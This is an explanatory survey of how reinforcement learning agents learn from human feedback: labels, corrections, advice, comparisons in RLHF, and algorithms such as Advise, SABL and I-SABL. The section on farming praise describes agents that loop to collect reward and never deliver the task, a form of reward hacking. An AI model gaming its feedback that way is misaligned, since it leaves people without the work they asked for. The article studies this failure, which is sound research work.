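# Learning human preferences from corrections, advice and directional feedback

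## What can a person tell a learning agent besides a score?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Usually a designer writes the reward as a formula in advance and the agent then practises alone. For many tasks nobody can write a good formula, but plenty of people could still teach the task by naming the right action, asking for a little more or less of something, taking over the controls, or explaining what went wrong. Researchers who study learning from human feedback look for algorithms that turn such signals into behaviour. The idea goes back to the early years of artificial intelligence. McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) described an "Advice Taker", a program that people would teach by telling it things.

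### Reward, value and advantage

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a full cup of coffee across a desk where a laptop lies open. The state, s, is the situation at one moment, which here means the positions of the arm, the cup and the laptop. The action, a, is the arm's next movement. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent picks action a in state s. The reward, r(s, a), is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a).

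A single reward is a poor guide to action, because a movement that brings no penalty now may lead to a spill two seconds later. Algorithms therefore estimate sums of future reward. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) defines the quantities that most of these algorithms use. In the formulas, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

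- Action value, the total to expect after taking action a and following the policy from then on: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with the sum over next states s′.
- State value, the total to expect from following the policy straight away: V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), with the sum over actions a.
- Advantage, how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

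Suppose delivering the cup is worth 10, spilling it on the laptop −100, and taking a detour −2, with no discounting. Carrying the cup over the laptop ends in a spill one time in ten, so its action value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Going around always works, so its action value is 10 − 2 = 8. If the robot picks each route half the time, the state value is 3.5 and going around has an advantage of 4.5. If the robot improves until it goes around nine times in ten, the state value rises to 7.1 and the advantage of going around falls to 0.9, though its action value is still 8. A teacher whose praise fades as the robot improves may therefore be giving feedback that is closer to an advantage than to a reward.

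Much of this calculation depends on the −100, which somebody had to choose. Few people could say how many seconds of delay a ruined laptop is worth. If the designer had set the spill at −5, the route over the laptop would score higher, with 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 compared with 8 for going around. Metz, Lindner and colleagues note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that in many real problems, writing down a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem itself.

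### The same cup, eight signals

A person standing next to the robot has a good deal more to offer than a number.

| Signal | What the person does | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Rates the trip over the laptop 2 out of 10 | Which route would have earned a 9 |
| Right/wrong label | Presses "wrong" as the cup crosses the keyboard | Which of the other movements was right |
| Action advice | Says "go left" before the arm reaches the laptop | Whether left is also right on another desk |
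| Directional correction | Says "further left" while the arm is moving | How much further |
| Absolute correction | Specifies that the arm should have moved 30 cm left at that point | Whether 25 cm would have done as well |
| Intervention | Takes hold of the arm, steers it round the laptop and lets go | Whether the movement before that was good or merely tolerable |
| Written comment | Writes "keep drinks away from electronics" | How far "away" is, and whether a lamp counts |
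| Comparison | Watches two attempts and prefers the second | Which part of the second attempt made it better |

Some signals rule out far more than others. Suppose the robot has a hundred possible movements and exactly one is right. If the person correctly says "wrong" after the robot tries one, that eliminates one movement, while correct advice about which movement to make eliminates 99. If the movement is an angle on a continuous scale, "wrong" excludes only the angle tried, but "further left" also excludes every angle to its right. This is the practical reason to look beyond scores, though it holds only when the person is right. A mistaken signal does more damage if it excludes more.

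Richer signals also require more expertise from the teacher. In *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) rank absolute corrections as the most informative and the most demanding of expertise, followed by directional corrections, then scores and labels, then comparisons. Someone who has never controlled a robot arm can tell whether a laptop got wet, but specifying how the arm's six joints should move is harder.

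### How researchers sort the signals

*Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) gives the most detailed taxonomy of advice. It defines advice as any teaching signal that a person can give without carrying out the task, which separates it from demonstration. It then divides advice by whether its meaning depends on when it is given.

General advice means the same thing whatever state the agent is in, and a person can give it before learning starts. It can be a constraint ("never tilt a full cup"), an if-then rule or a plan with several steps. Contextual advice gets part of its meaning from the state in which the person gives it. For example, "go left" is useless without knowing where the arm was at the time. Contextual advice is guidance if it is about what to do next, and feedback if it is about what the agent has already done. Guidance may narrow the options to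 a few actions or name a single one, which Najar and Chetouani call a contextual instruction. Feedback may be evaluative, such as a score, label or comparison, or corrective, such as "you should have moved 30 cm left".

"Go left" applies to the robot's current state if the person is giving guidance, but to an earlier state if they are giving feedback. An algorithm that mistakes feedback for guidance will teach the robot to swing left after it has already passed the laptop.

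General and contextual advice also fail in different ways. To write a good general rule, the teacher has to foresee the situations in which it will apply and know what the robot can sense. But a rule such as "if the cup is full and a device is within 50 cm, go around" includes the conditions under which it applies. Contextual advice is far easier to give, but the agent has to work out those conditions itself. A robot that hears "go left" once can't tell whether the reason was the laptop, the full cup or the edge of the desk.

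Two of the eight signals, interventions and written comments, fit the scheme badly. A person who intervenes carries out part of the task, which the definition of advice excludes, yet Najar and Chetouani list corrective demonstrations under corrective feedback. A written comment can cover several branches at once. For example, "too close; swing wider, and keep drinks away from electronics" contains an evaluation, a correction and a general rule.

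Celemin and colleagues classify feedback differently, by whether it judges the behaviour or shows how to act, and whether it is absolute or relative. This gives four categories: scores and labels (absolute judgments), comparisons (relative judgments), absolute corrections, and relative corrections, which are the directional ones in the table above. They treat interventions as a way of giving absolute corrections. The grid is useful, but Metz and colleagues, whose own taxonomy has nine dimensions, define "relative" differently. They call feedback relative whenever it compares two behaviours, so every correction is relative, including one that supplies the exact action. Another of their dimensions is whether the person volunteers the feedback or answers a query, which affects how the robot can interpret silence. If the owner of the laptop is free to object at any time and does not, the robot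 has some evidence that it is doing fine.

Other words are used less consistently. Najar and Chetouani found "advice" used for any outside input that influences the agent's decisions, for a suggestion of one action under a stated condition, for right/wrong judgments, and occasionally for demonstrations. Many authors use "feedback" to mean only evaluative feedback, while others use it to mean corrections. "Guidance" can refer to teaching in general or to a short list of permitted actions.

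Griffith and colleagues introduced the term "policy shaping" in 2013 for a method that treats "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best and multiplies the resulting probabilities by those of the agent's own policy. Celemin and colleagues use the term only for that method and its descendants, while Najar and Chetouani use it for every method that applies advice directly to the policy rather than to the reward or the value estimates. The acronym COACH also refers to two unrelated algorithms. Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans learns from praise and blame, and COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans learns from "increase" and "decrease" signals. Below, "action advice" means naming the action to take in the present state, and "policy shaping" is used in Griffith and colleagues' sense.

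### Comparisons and RLHF

Comparisons are by far the most widely used of the eight signals because of their role in training language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) outlines three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between its responses and fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts how much people would value a response. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples new responses, rates them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model towards higher ratings. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Comparisons dominate RLHF so much that many people read the "feedback" in its name as "preferences", as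 Metz and colleagues observe.

A comparison contains no number, so the reward model needs a rule that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing an agent's learned model of its environment with human preferences, has it in the standard form, for two attempts A and B with learned rewards R(A) and R(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

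If the reward model currently gives 3 to the trip around the laptop and 1 to the trip over it, the difference is 2 and the predicted chance that a person prefers the detour is 88%. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose the detour, the loss is 0.13 and the rewards barely change. If they chose the trip over the laptop, the loss is 2.13 and training pushes the two rewards strongly toward each other. When a person calls it a tie, the training target is 50%, which the model can match only by giving both attempts the same reward.

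The formula uses only the difference in reward between the two attempts. Adding 100 to both rewards changes no prediction, so comparisons alone cannot establish whether either attempt was any good. A person can still prefer one of two attempts when both end in a spill. The formula also assumes that people make mistakes when two options are close in reward and almost never when they are far apart. At a difference of 10, it predicts one wrong answer in about 22,000. A tired annotator who clicks at random one time in twenty would make far more mistakes than that.

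### Learning what to do, or learning what the person wants

RLHF first learns a reward and then derives a policy from it, while other methods adjust the policy directly. Zhang and colleagues describe the same distinction in learning from demonstrations. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's action in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated actions are the best ones, and then trains a policy on that reward. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, since most of its algorithms have to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem each time they revise their estimate of the reward.

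The same type of feedback can be used to train a policy directly or to learn a separate model, such as a reward function, that guides the agent's behavior. When a person pushes a robot arm off its planned path, some of the methods that Celemin and colleagues review add the new path to the policy's training data, while others use it to re-estimate the weights in a reward function. Interventions are usually used to train a policy, but one navigation system uses them to train a predictor of when the human will take over, and a planner then avoids those situations. Even praise and blame, which resemble rewards, can be used to update a policy without a reward model.

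The choice may make no visible difference until the desk or the robot changes. Suppose the robot gets a new motor, and the command that used to move the cup 30 cm now moves it only 20. A policy that has learned to issue this command next to the laptop will carry the coffee over the keyboard. A reward that penalises coffee over keyboards is still correct, and the robot can practise against it until it finds a command that works. Arora and Doshi argue more generally in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that even slight changes in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a learned policy unusable while leaving the reward intact. *DrS* (2024), which learns rewards for robot tasks with several stages, offers some practical support, reporting cases in which retraining from the learned reward worked better than carrying over the old policy.

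But this argument holds only if the agent has learned the right reward, and behaviour alone is rarely enough to identify it. Consider a reward for keeping the cup clear of the laptop and a reward for issuing the 30 cm command. With the old motor, both make the same route best, so observing that route can't distinguish them. With the new motor, the first still protects the laptop, but the second rewards the robot for soaking it. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) traces the problem to bonus terms that depend on the state an action led to in training. These terms don't change the best policy in the training environment, so nothing there pushes the learner to drop them, and they become wrong when the same action leads to a different state.

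*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this worry is justified. For a wide class of assumptions about how behaviour reflects reward, no method can guarantee that a reward learned under one set of dynamics has the same best policies as the intended reward under another, even if the two sets are nearly identical. The same holds if the discount factor changes. A learned reward may still transfer well in a given case, as it did in *DrS*. But the argument for learning rewards because they transfer depends on whether the person's signals distinguish the intended reward from others that fit the same behaviour. A hundred smooth trips around the laptop will not do that, whereas the remark "I don't care how you move, just keep the laptop dry" would, provided the robot can interpret it.

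## How does policy shaping use "right" and "wrong"?

The simplest way to use a "right" or "wrong" button is to count each "right" as a reward of +1 and each "wrong" as −1, and let the agent maximise the total. This can teach the agent the wrong behaviour even if every press is correct.

### How an agent can farm praise

Suppose the owner gives the coffee robot 1 point of praise for each step closer and nothing for a step back, and the task ends when the robot hands over the cup. The discount factor is 0.9. When the robot is one step away, handing over the cup earns 1 more point. Stepping back and then forward again, forever, earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 4.74, so a robot that maximises praise will never deliver the coffee. Taking off half a point for each step back does not fix this, because the loop still earns 2.11. The penalty has to exceed 0.71 before delivery becomes the better choice.

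A positive reward cycle is a series of actions that brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain in reward. People create them easily. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Each person responded to all 24 possible moves on a scale from an electric shock to a few treats, and 36 of the 39 produced at least one positive reward cycle. One group of 16 people tended to reward any step onto the path, including steps away from the house.

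In a later experiment, 180 people trained virtual dogs that learned as they went. People succeeded with the dogs that took feedback as a sign of which action was correct, but they could not teach the whole task to any of the four kinds of dog that maximised reward. The reward-maximising dogs were capable of learning the task, since they all mastered it in simulation when a program rewarded them highly for reaching the house and punished them for entering the garden or walking backwards.

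Real trainers' praise has the same effect in other tasks. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) used recordings of 19 people training a simulated car to climb a hill. They fitted a model of each person's praise and let agents maximise it. Without discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of them did. These agents collected more predicted praise than the ones that reached the top, partly because trainers mostly gave positive reward. Across this task and Tetris, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative reward.

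One remedy is to set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent considers only the praise for its next action. The coffee robot then hands over the cup, because that earns 1 point and stepping back earns 0. This works if the owner has thought ahead and praises only steps that lead to a useful result. Designers can also add "potential-based" rewards, whose formula prevents the agent from gaining points by repeating a loop, but people do not naturally praise according to that formula.

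### Treating a label as evidence

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) treats a label as evidence instead of a reward. Its algorithm, Advise, describes the teacher with a single parameter, the consistency C, which is the probability that a label agrees with the best action.

Suppose that in one state a person has labelled action a "right" r times and "wrong" w times. If a is a good action, the probability of those labels is C^r (1−C)^w. If it is a bad one, each "right" is a mistake and each "wrong" is correct, so the probability is (1−C)^r C^w. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

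P(a is good | labels) = C^r (1−C)^w / (C^r (1−C)^w + (1−C)^r C^w).

Dividing the top and bottom by C^w (1−C)^w leaves

P(a is good | labels) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1−C)^Δ), where Δ = r − w.

Only the difference Δ between the counts matters, so five "rights" and three "wrongs" have the same effect as two "rights". The probability that the action is optimal follows the same S-shaped curve in Δ that RLHF uses for comparisons.

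This version allows several actions in a state to be good. Griffith and colleagues add the assumption that the teacher has exactly one best action in mind. Then the hypothesis "a is best" also implies that every other action is not, so labels on the other actions count as well. The probability of all the labels in that state becomes

C^(r_a) (1−C)^(w_a) × Π (1−C)^(r_j) C^(w_j), with the product over the other actions j.

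Dividing this by the same expression with every action treated as bad, which is the same number whichever action is best, leaves a simple rule:

P(a is best | labels) ∝ (C / (1−C))^Δ.

If C is 0.8, each net "right" multiplies an action's weight by 4 and each net "wrong" divides it by 4. If C is 0.55, the factor is only 1.22, and if C is 0.5, the labels change nothing.

The agent also learns from the ordinary reward, which gives it a second estimate of which action is best. Advise multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales the result to sum to 1. Suppose the coffee robot has three options next to the laptop, and by luck it has not yet spilled anything, so its experience favours going over the laptop.

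| Action | Labels so far | Δ | Weight, 4^Δ | Policy from labels | Policy from reward | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go around | 3 right, 1 wrong | +2 | 16 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Go over | 1 wrong | −1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Wait | none | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Five labels, one of which contradicts the others, are enough to overturn the robot's preference. Much of this change comes from assuming that only one action is best. Waiting received no labels, but its probability falls from 0.30 to 0.08 because the praise for going around counts against it. The version that allows several good actions gives combined probabilities of 0.43, 0.23 and 0.34 from the same labels.

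### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the probabilities is correct under Bayes' rule if no action is favoured at the outset and the two sources are independent once we know which action is best. In practice, one event can mislead both sources. If the robot goes around the laptop and spills the coffee because somebody bumped the table, the robot lowers its estimate of going around, and its owner, who saw the accident, may press "wrong". Advise then treats one accident as two independent pieces of evidence against going around.

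The labels also have to be independent, but people who misjudge a move once will probably misjudge it again. Five identical mistakes at C = 0.8 multiply the weight of a bad action by 4⁵ = 1,024, even though they may all come from one misunderstanding.

In the reviews that NIPS published with the authors' reply, one reviewer of *Policy Shaping* also objected that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even if one is less reliable. The authors answered that the probabilities already express reliability, because a teacher with C near 0.5 produces a nearly flat policy, which leaves the other one nearly unchanged. This is right about the teacher, but the agent's own probabilities must also be accurate. Griffith and colleagues obtained them from Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution over each action's value instead of a single estimate. The agent draws many samples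 from these distributions and counts how often each action has the highest value. The researchers found that this method becomes confident too quickly, so they tuned an extra exploration setting by hand for each game. An agent that is 99% sure of the wrong action needs four net "rights" from a teacher with C = 0.8 before it prefers the alternative, and 23 from a teacher with C = 0.55.

Another reviewer asked about trainers who change their standards on purpose. To teach a rat to pull a chain, for example, a trainer first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, then only for pulling it. The reply was that such labels would guide exploration and that the policy learned from reward would take over once the labels stopped. But Advise does not discount old labels or treat silence as feedback, so early praise keeps its full weight until the trainer contradicts it or the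 agent's own experience outweighs it.

### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that convert labels into numbers. All three store the feedback for an action in a table H, using a fixed amount for "right" and the negative of that amount for "wrong". An influence B rises with each label and decays over time.

- Reward shaping adds B × H to the reward, so praise enters the agent's estimates of long-term value.
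- Action biasing adds B × H to an action's estimated value only when the agent chooses what to do. The estimates themselves stay as they were.
- Control sharing takes the action with the highest H with probability B, and otherwise lets the agent choose as usual.

The last two were strong competitors, since Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, had found them the best of four techniques on two control tasks. In their tests, a technique did better the more directly it affected the choice of action and worse the more it interfered with value learning.

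The experiments used small versions of two games. Pac-Man had a 5 × 5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger had a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. The agent received 500 points for winning, −500 for losing and −1 for each move. The teacher was a program with a hand-made list of the best action in each state. It labelled a fraction L of the agent's actions and was correct with probability C. Where several actions were equally good, the experimenters took 10 points off all but one, so the assumption of a single best action always held.

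Their results table has a probable misprint. Under "reduced consistency" it gives L = 0.1 and C = 1, and under "reduced frequency" L = 1 and C = 0.55, while the text and the figures have these the other way round. The scores fit the text better, since the heaviest losses then come from a teacher who is wrong 45% of the time rather than from one who is always right but rarely speaks. Read that way, these were the gains in reward over 300 games compared with an agent that had no teacher, as a share of the maximum possible:

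| Teacher | Game | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1, C = 1 | Pac-Man | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| L = 1, C = 1 | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| L = 1, C = 0.55 | Pac-Man | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 | −0.01 |
| L = 1, C = 0.55 | Frogger | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1 | Pac-Man | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| L = 0.1, C = 1 | Frogger | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
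| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Pac-Man | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Frogger | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Advise performed best in six of the eight cases and never did noticeably worse than an agent without a teacher. Action biasing did better in the other two, by a negligible margin in Frogger with C = 0.55 and by a clearer one in Pac-Man with L = 0.5 and C = 0.8. Griffith and colleagues say that action biasing relies too heavily on the teacher's labels, which helped in the Pac-Man case because the labels were frequent and mostly correct. Advise also learned faster in that case when they set its estimate of C above the true value.

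Positive reward cycles also occurred in the experiment. When labels were sparse or inconsistent, the reward-shaping agent could get stuck in endless loops. In Frogger, the experimenters had to reduce the value of a label from 100 points to 1 to prevent this. In Pac-Man, the agent oscillated between two neighbouring squares until the ghost drove it away.

Advise had an advantage in the comparison because it received the true value of C in every condition, while the other methods kept settings tuned for a perfect teacher. Griffith and colleagues partly checked whether this mattered by trying other label values for action biasing. Large values suited the more reliable teacher, but in Pac-Man with C = 0.55 the best value they tried was zero, which means ignoring the teacher. The right value also depends on the game. On a 6 × 6 Frogger board with four cars, Advise still helped, but the other three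 methods made almost no difference with their old settings because their influence decayed long before the agent had learned the larger game.

The feedback in that larger test was also far from what a person pressing a button would give. Advise counts labels separately for each state, and this board had 33,360 states. The simulated teacher labelled half of the agent's moves over 50,000 games, which would be 250,000 labels even if each game lasted only ten moves. One reviewer doubted that the improvement justified so much information, and pointed out that a teacher who knows the best action in every state could simply demonstrate it.

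### Is a count of labels just another value?

The same reviewer questioned the paper's central claim, that Advise does not convert feedback into rewards or values, because Δ is a number that goes up with praise and down with blame. Griffith and colleagues replied that they use Δ only to estimate how likely an action is to be best, and that it never mixes with the values inside the reinforcement learning algorithm.

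Taking logarithms shows how much the reviewer got right. Apart from a constant, the combined policy is

log P(a) = log P(a from reward) + Δ × log(C / (1−C)).

So Advise adds a bonus for each net label, much as action biasing does. For some learners the two methods are practically the same. Many agents choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action value and τ is a "temperature" that sets how much they experiment. Multiplying these probabilities by the label weights has the same effect as adding τ × Δ × log(C / (1−C)) to Q. With τ = 1.5 and C = 0.8, each net "right" is worth about 2.1 points of reward. Choosing τ therefore also sets an exchange rate between praise and reward, which Advise was supposed to remove.

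The interpretation still has practical consequences. A designer can estimate C by checking a person's labels in a few states where the answer is known, but can't learn from the person whether a "right" should be worth 1 point or 100. The bonus also never enters the estimates of long-term value, so the coffee robot gains nothing by stepping back to earn more praise later. Action biasing shares this second advantage. If someone praises steps in both directions, as some of the dog trainers did, Δ is the same for both and the robot chooses between them based on its own experience.

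Treating labels as evidence also differs from averaging them. One "right" and ten "rights" both average +1, but ten are far stronger evidence. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) compared the two approaches with real trainers, who taught a cartoon dog to chase away rats coming from 12 directions. The evidence-based algorithm, SABL, learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that averaged labels as numbers. Loops cannot explain this gap, because the dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared. But SABL also differed by using only the last label for each action, which let trainers correct a slip, while the other two algorithms added up all the labels.

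### Twenty-six human teachers

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tested policy shaping with 26 volunteers, who watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". Everyone judged the same moves. The researchers then gave each person's labels to a new agent, which played 1,000 games while also learning from the score. They assumed C = 0.7 and used the version of the formula that allows several good actions. For comparison, they built an "oracle" from a policy that always won and used it to label the same videos.

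People were silent about 30% of the time, so the experiment also varied what silence was supposed to mean. Everybody first labelled two videos with no instructions about it. Then half were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. They judged mirror images of the same videos, so that they would not recognise them. The average scores over the 1,000 games were:

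| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People, told silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

People beat the oracle because its feedback was based on only one way to win. It labelled a move "wrong" whenever its own policy would have chosen a different one, even if the move was part of another winning strategy, and it gave no feedback on moves that had not come up during its training. People approved of any move that looked sensible. The oracle was therefore an imperfect teacher, and one that accepted every winning move might well have scored higher, but Cederborg and colleagues did not test this.

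Their margins of error are too small because they treat 30 training runs with the same person's labels as 30 independent results. Even if all the variation came from differences between the 26 people, the margins would be about ±6 points on board 2 and ±22 on board 3, still smaller than the 18- and 41-point advantages over the oracle. The difference between the two instructions about silence is less certain, since each group had only 13 people.

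*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), cites this experiment as validating Advise on human trainers. The experiment does show that ordinary people's labels are good enough for Advise to use. But the volunteers didn't teach a live agent, so they never had to keep up with one or react to its changing mistakes.

### What does silence mean?

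Advise ignores silence. Cederborg and colleagues tried counting it as "good" or as "bad", and counting it as "good" raised the scores, even with feedback from people who had been told that silence meant "bad". This may reflect the videos rather than how people use silence. The experimenters had played the recorded games themselves and won some of them, while random play nearly always loses. Labelling every move in the videos "good" also worked better than labelling every move "bad", so an agent could benefit from treating silence as approval whatever the person meant by it.

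Loftin and colleagues found that trainers often stayed silent when an action was wrong. In 125 of 227 sessions, trainers usually rewarded correct actions and usually did nothing about wrong ones. In 93 sessions they usually responded to both, and in just 6 they mostly punished wrong actions and did nothing about correct ones. Many of these trainers came from dog-training groups, where the standard advice is to reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, usually responded to both in 151 of 178 sessions with the same cartoon dog.

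Their model turns this into a calculation. Let ε be the probability that the trainer misjudges an action, μ₊ the probability of staying silent after judging it correct, and μ₋ the probability of staying silent after judging it wrong. Then

P(silence | correct action) = (1−ε) μ₊ + ε μ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = ε μ₊ + (1−ε) μ₋.

Suppose a trainer misjudges one action in ten, and stays silent after 10% of the actions that seem correct and 90% of those that seem wrong. The probability of silence is then 0.18 after a correct action and 0.82 after a wrong one, so silence multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by about 4.6. An explicit "wrong" from the same trainer multiplies them by 9. If the trainer is equally likely to stay silent in both cases, silence carries no information, and Advise correctly ignores it.

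An agent rarely knows a trainer's habits in advance, but it can infer them. Once explicit labels show which action is correct in some situations, the agent can check whether the trainer tends to be silent after correct actions or after mistakes. I-SABL, a second algorithm by Loftin and colleagues, does this. It scores each action as α × Δ + β × (number of silences), where β is positive for trainers who are silent when satisfied and negative for those who are silent when they disapprove. In a study with mostly experienced dog trainers, I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, which ignored silence. The two algorithms learned three quarters of the task about equally fast. I-SABL did better only after that, once it had seen enough labels to infer what the trainer's silence meant.

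## How does an agent use advice about its next action?

A label of "right" or "wrong" comes after the agent has acted. Advice such as "go left" comes before, so the agent can simply follow it. It takes the advised action, observes the reward and the next state, and updates its estimates as if it had chosen the action itself. A common update is the Q-learning rule, where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1:

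Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], with the maximum over the next actions a′.

This rule uses what happened after the action, but not the fact that somebody recommended it. Suppose the coffee robot starts with every value at 0, gets a reward of −0.1 for each step, and is told to go left when it is still ten steps from delivering the cup. If it goes left and α = 0.1, the value of going left drops to −0.01. The actions it has not tried still have a value of 0, so next time the robot will prefer one of them to the action its owner recommended. High starting values make this worse. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) found that agents with optimistic starting values put off repeating advised actions, and that agents with pessimistic ones benefited much more from advice.

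### When should a teacher speak?

Torrey and Taylor studied teachers that could give advice only a fixed number of times, n. Each teacher was a program that had already learned the game. It could see the student's situation and moves, but not the student's value estimates. They compared four ways of spending the advice:

- Early advising uses it in the first n states the student meets.
- Importance advising saves it for states where the choice of action matters.
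- Mistake correcting has the student announce its next action, and uses advice only in important states where the teacher would act differently.
- Predictive advising works the same way without announcements. The teacher trains a classifier on the student's moves in the previous game and uses it to guess the next move.

The importance of a state is the gap between the teacher's values for the best and worst actions:

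I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), with both taken over the actions a.

Next to the laptop, going around is worth 8 and going over is worth −1, so the importance is 9. On an empty stretch of desk, every movement might be worth about the same, so advice there would be wasted. But the formula uses only the best and worst values. If three movements are worth 8, 7.9 and −100, the importance is 108, even for a student that would never choose the worst one.

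In Pac-Man, the teachers could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. Students that described the game with 16 simple features could reach about 2,600 points. All four methods helped them learn faster, especially mistake correcting and predictive advising. Students with 7 better-designed features could reach 3,800 points. Mistake correcting helped these students most, and worked best when the teacher spread its advice over about 100 games, while early advising made no significant difference. Only mistake correcting and predictive advising allowed weaker teachers to help stronger students, which then outperformed their teachers.

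The gains were smaller in Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Teachers could give 100 pieces of advice. Mistake correcting and importance advising tended to have a small advantage. The classifier predicted the student's move correctly only 44–59% of the time, against 33% by chance, so predictive advising was no better than early advising in three of the four pairings. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to early advising, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each pair of teacher and student and reported the best one, while early advising had no setting to tune.

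### Remembering advice

A teacher has less need to ration advice if the agent remembers it. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) stored each recommendation with the state in which the agent received it. They tested this in Mountain Car, divided into 400 states, with a simulated adviser that was available on 47% of steps and correct 95% of the time, rates based on an earlier trial with people. An agent that used each piece of advice once received an average of 134,590 pieces per experiment, while one that stored advice received 255 and learned faster. Much of this reduction follows from the design, since the adviser never advised the second agent twice about the same state.

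At that accuracy, about 13 of the 255 stored recommendations would be wrong. An agent that always followed them did well for a few episodes, but as wrong ones accumulated, the car could no longer build up enough speed to climb the hill. Bignold and colleagues therefore had the agent follow stored advice 80% of the time at first, with this probability falling by 5% each episode. The rest of the time, the agent chose its own action, so it could learn from the reward which recommendations to abandon. When the adviser was correct only 47% of the time, the agent that stored advice still did worse than the one that discarded it, because it repeated the mistakes more often.

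A rule can cover many states. Bignold and colleagues arranged rules in a tree of exceptions. When the person disagrees with a move, the agent shows the current state next to the one for which the person gave the earlier rule. The person names a difference and recommends an action. The difference and the action form an exception to the earlier rule. This avoids much of the difficulty of writing general advice beforehand, because the person only has to explain why this case is different.

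In Mountain Car, two rules, to push right when moving right and otherwise push left, worked about as well as 254 separate recommendations. In a driving game, two rules matched 232 recommendations. But the simulated advisers already had the rules, so the experiment does not show how long a person would take to think of them. Correct advice could also do harm if it covered too little. When the adviser in Mountain Car gave advice only about the bottom of the valley, the agents ended up behaving worse than an agent without advice.

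### Sharing advice among similar states

A robot with continuous sensors almost never meets the same state twice, so to reuse advice it must recognise similar states. Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021), in *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, grouped states into clusters and shared advice within each cluster. With a realistic simulated adviser, an agent balancing a pole on a cart reached its final performance 100 episodes earlier than one that discarded advice, but a simulated household robot improved only slightly. The method used three clusters for the pole and four for the robot, whose state was a 64 × 64 colour image. Nguyen and colleagues warned that keeping advice for long with so few clusters would lead to many wrong suggestions.

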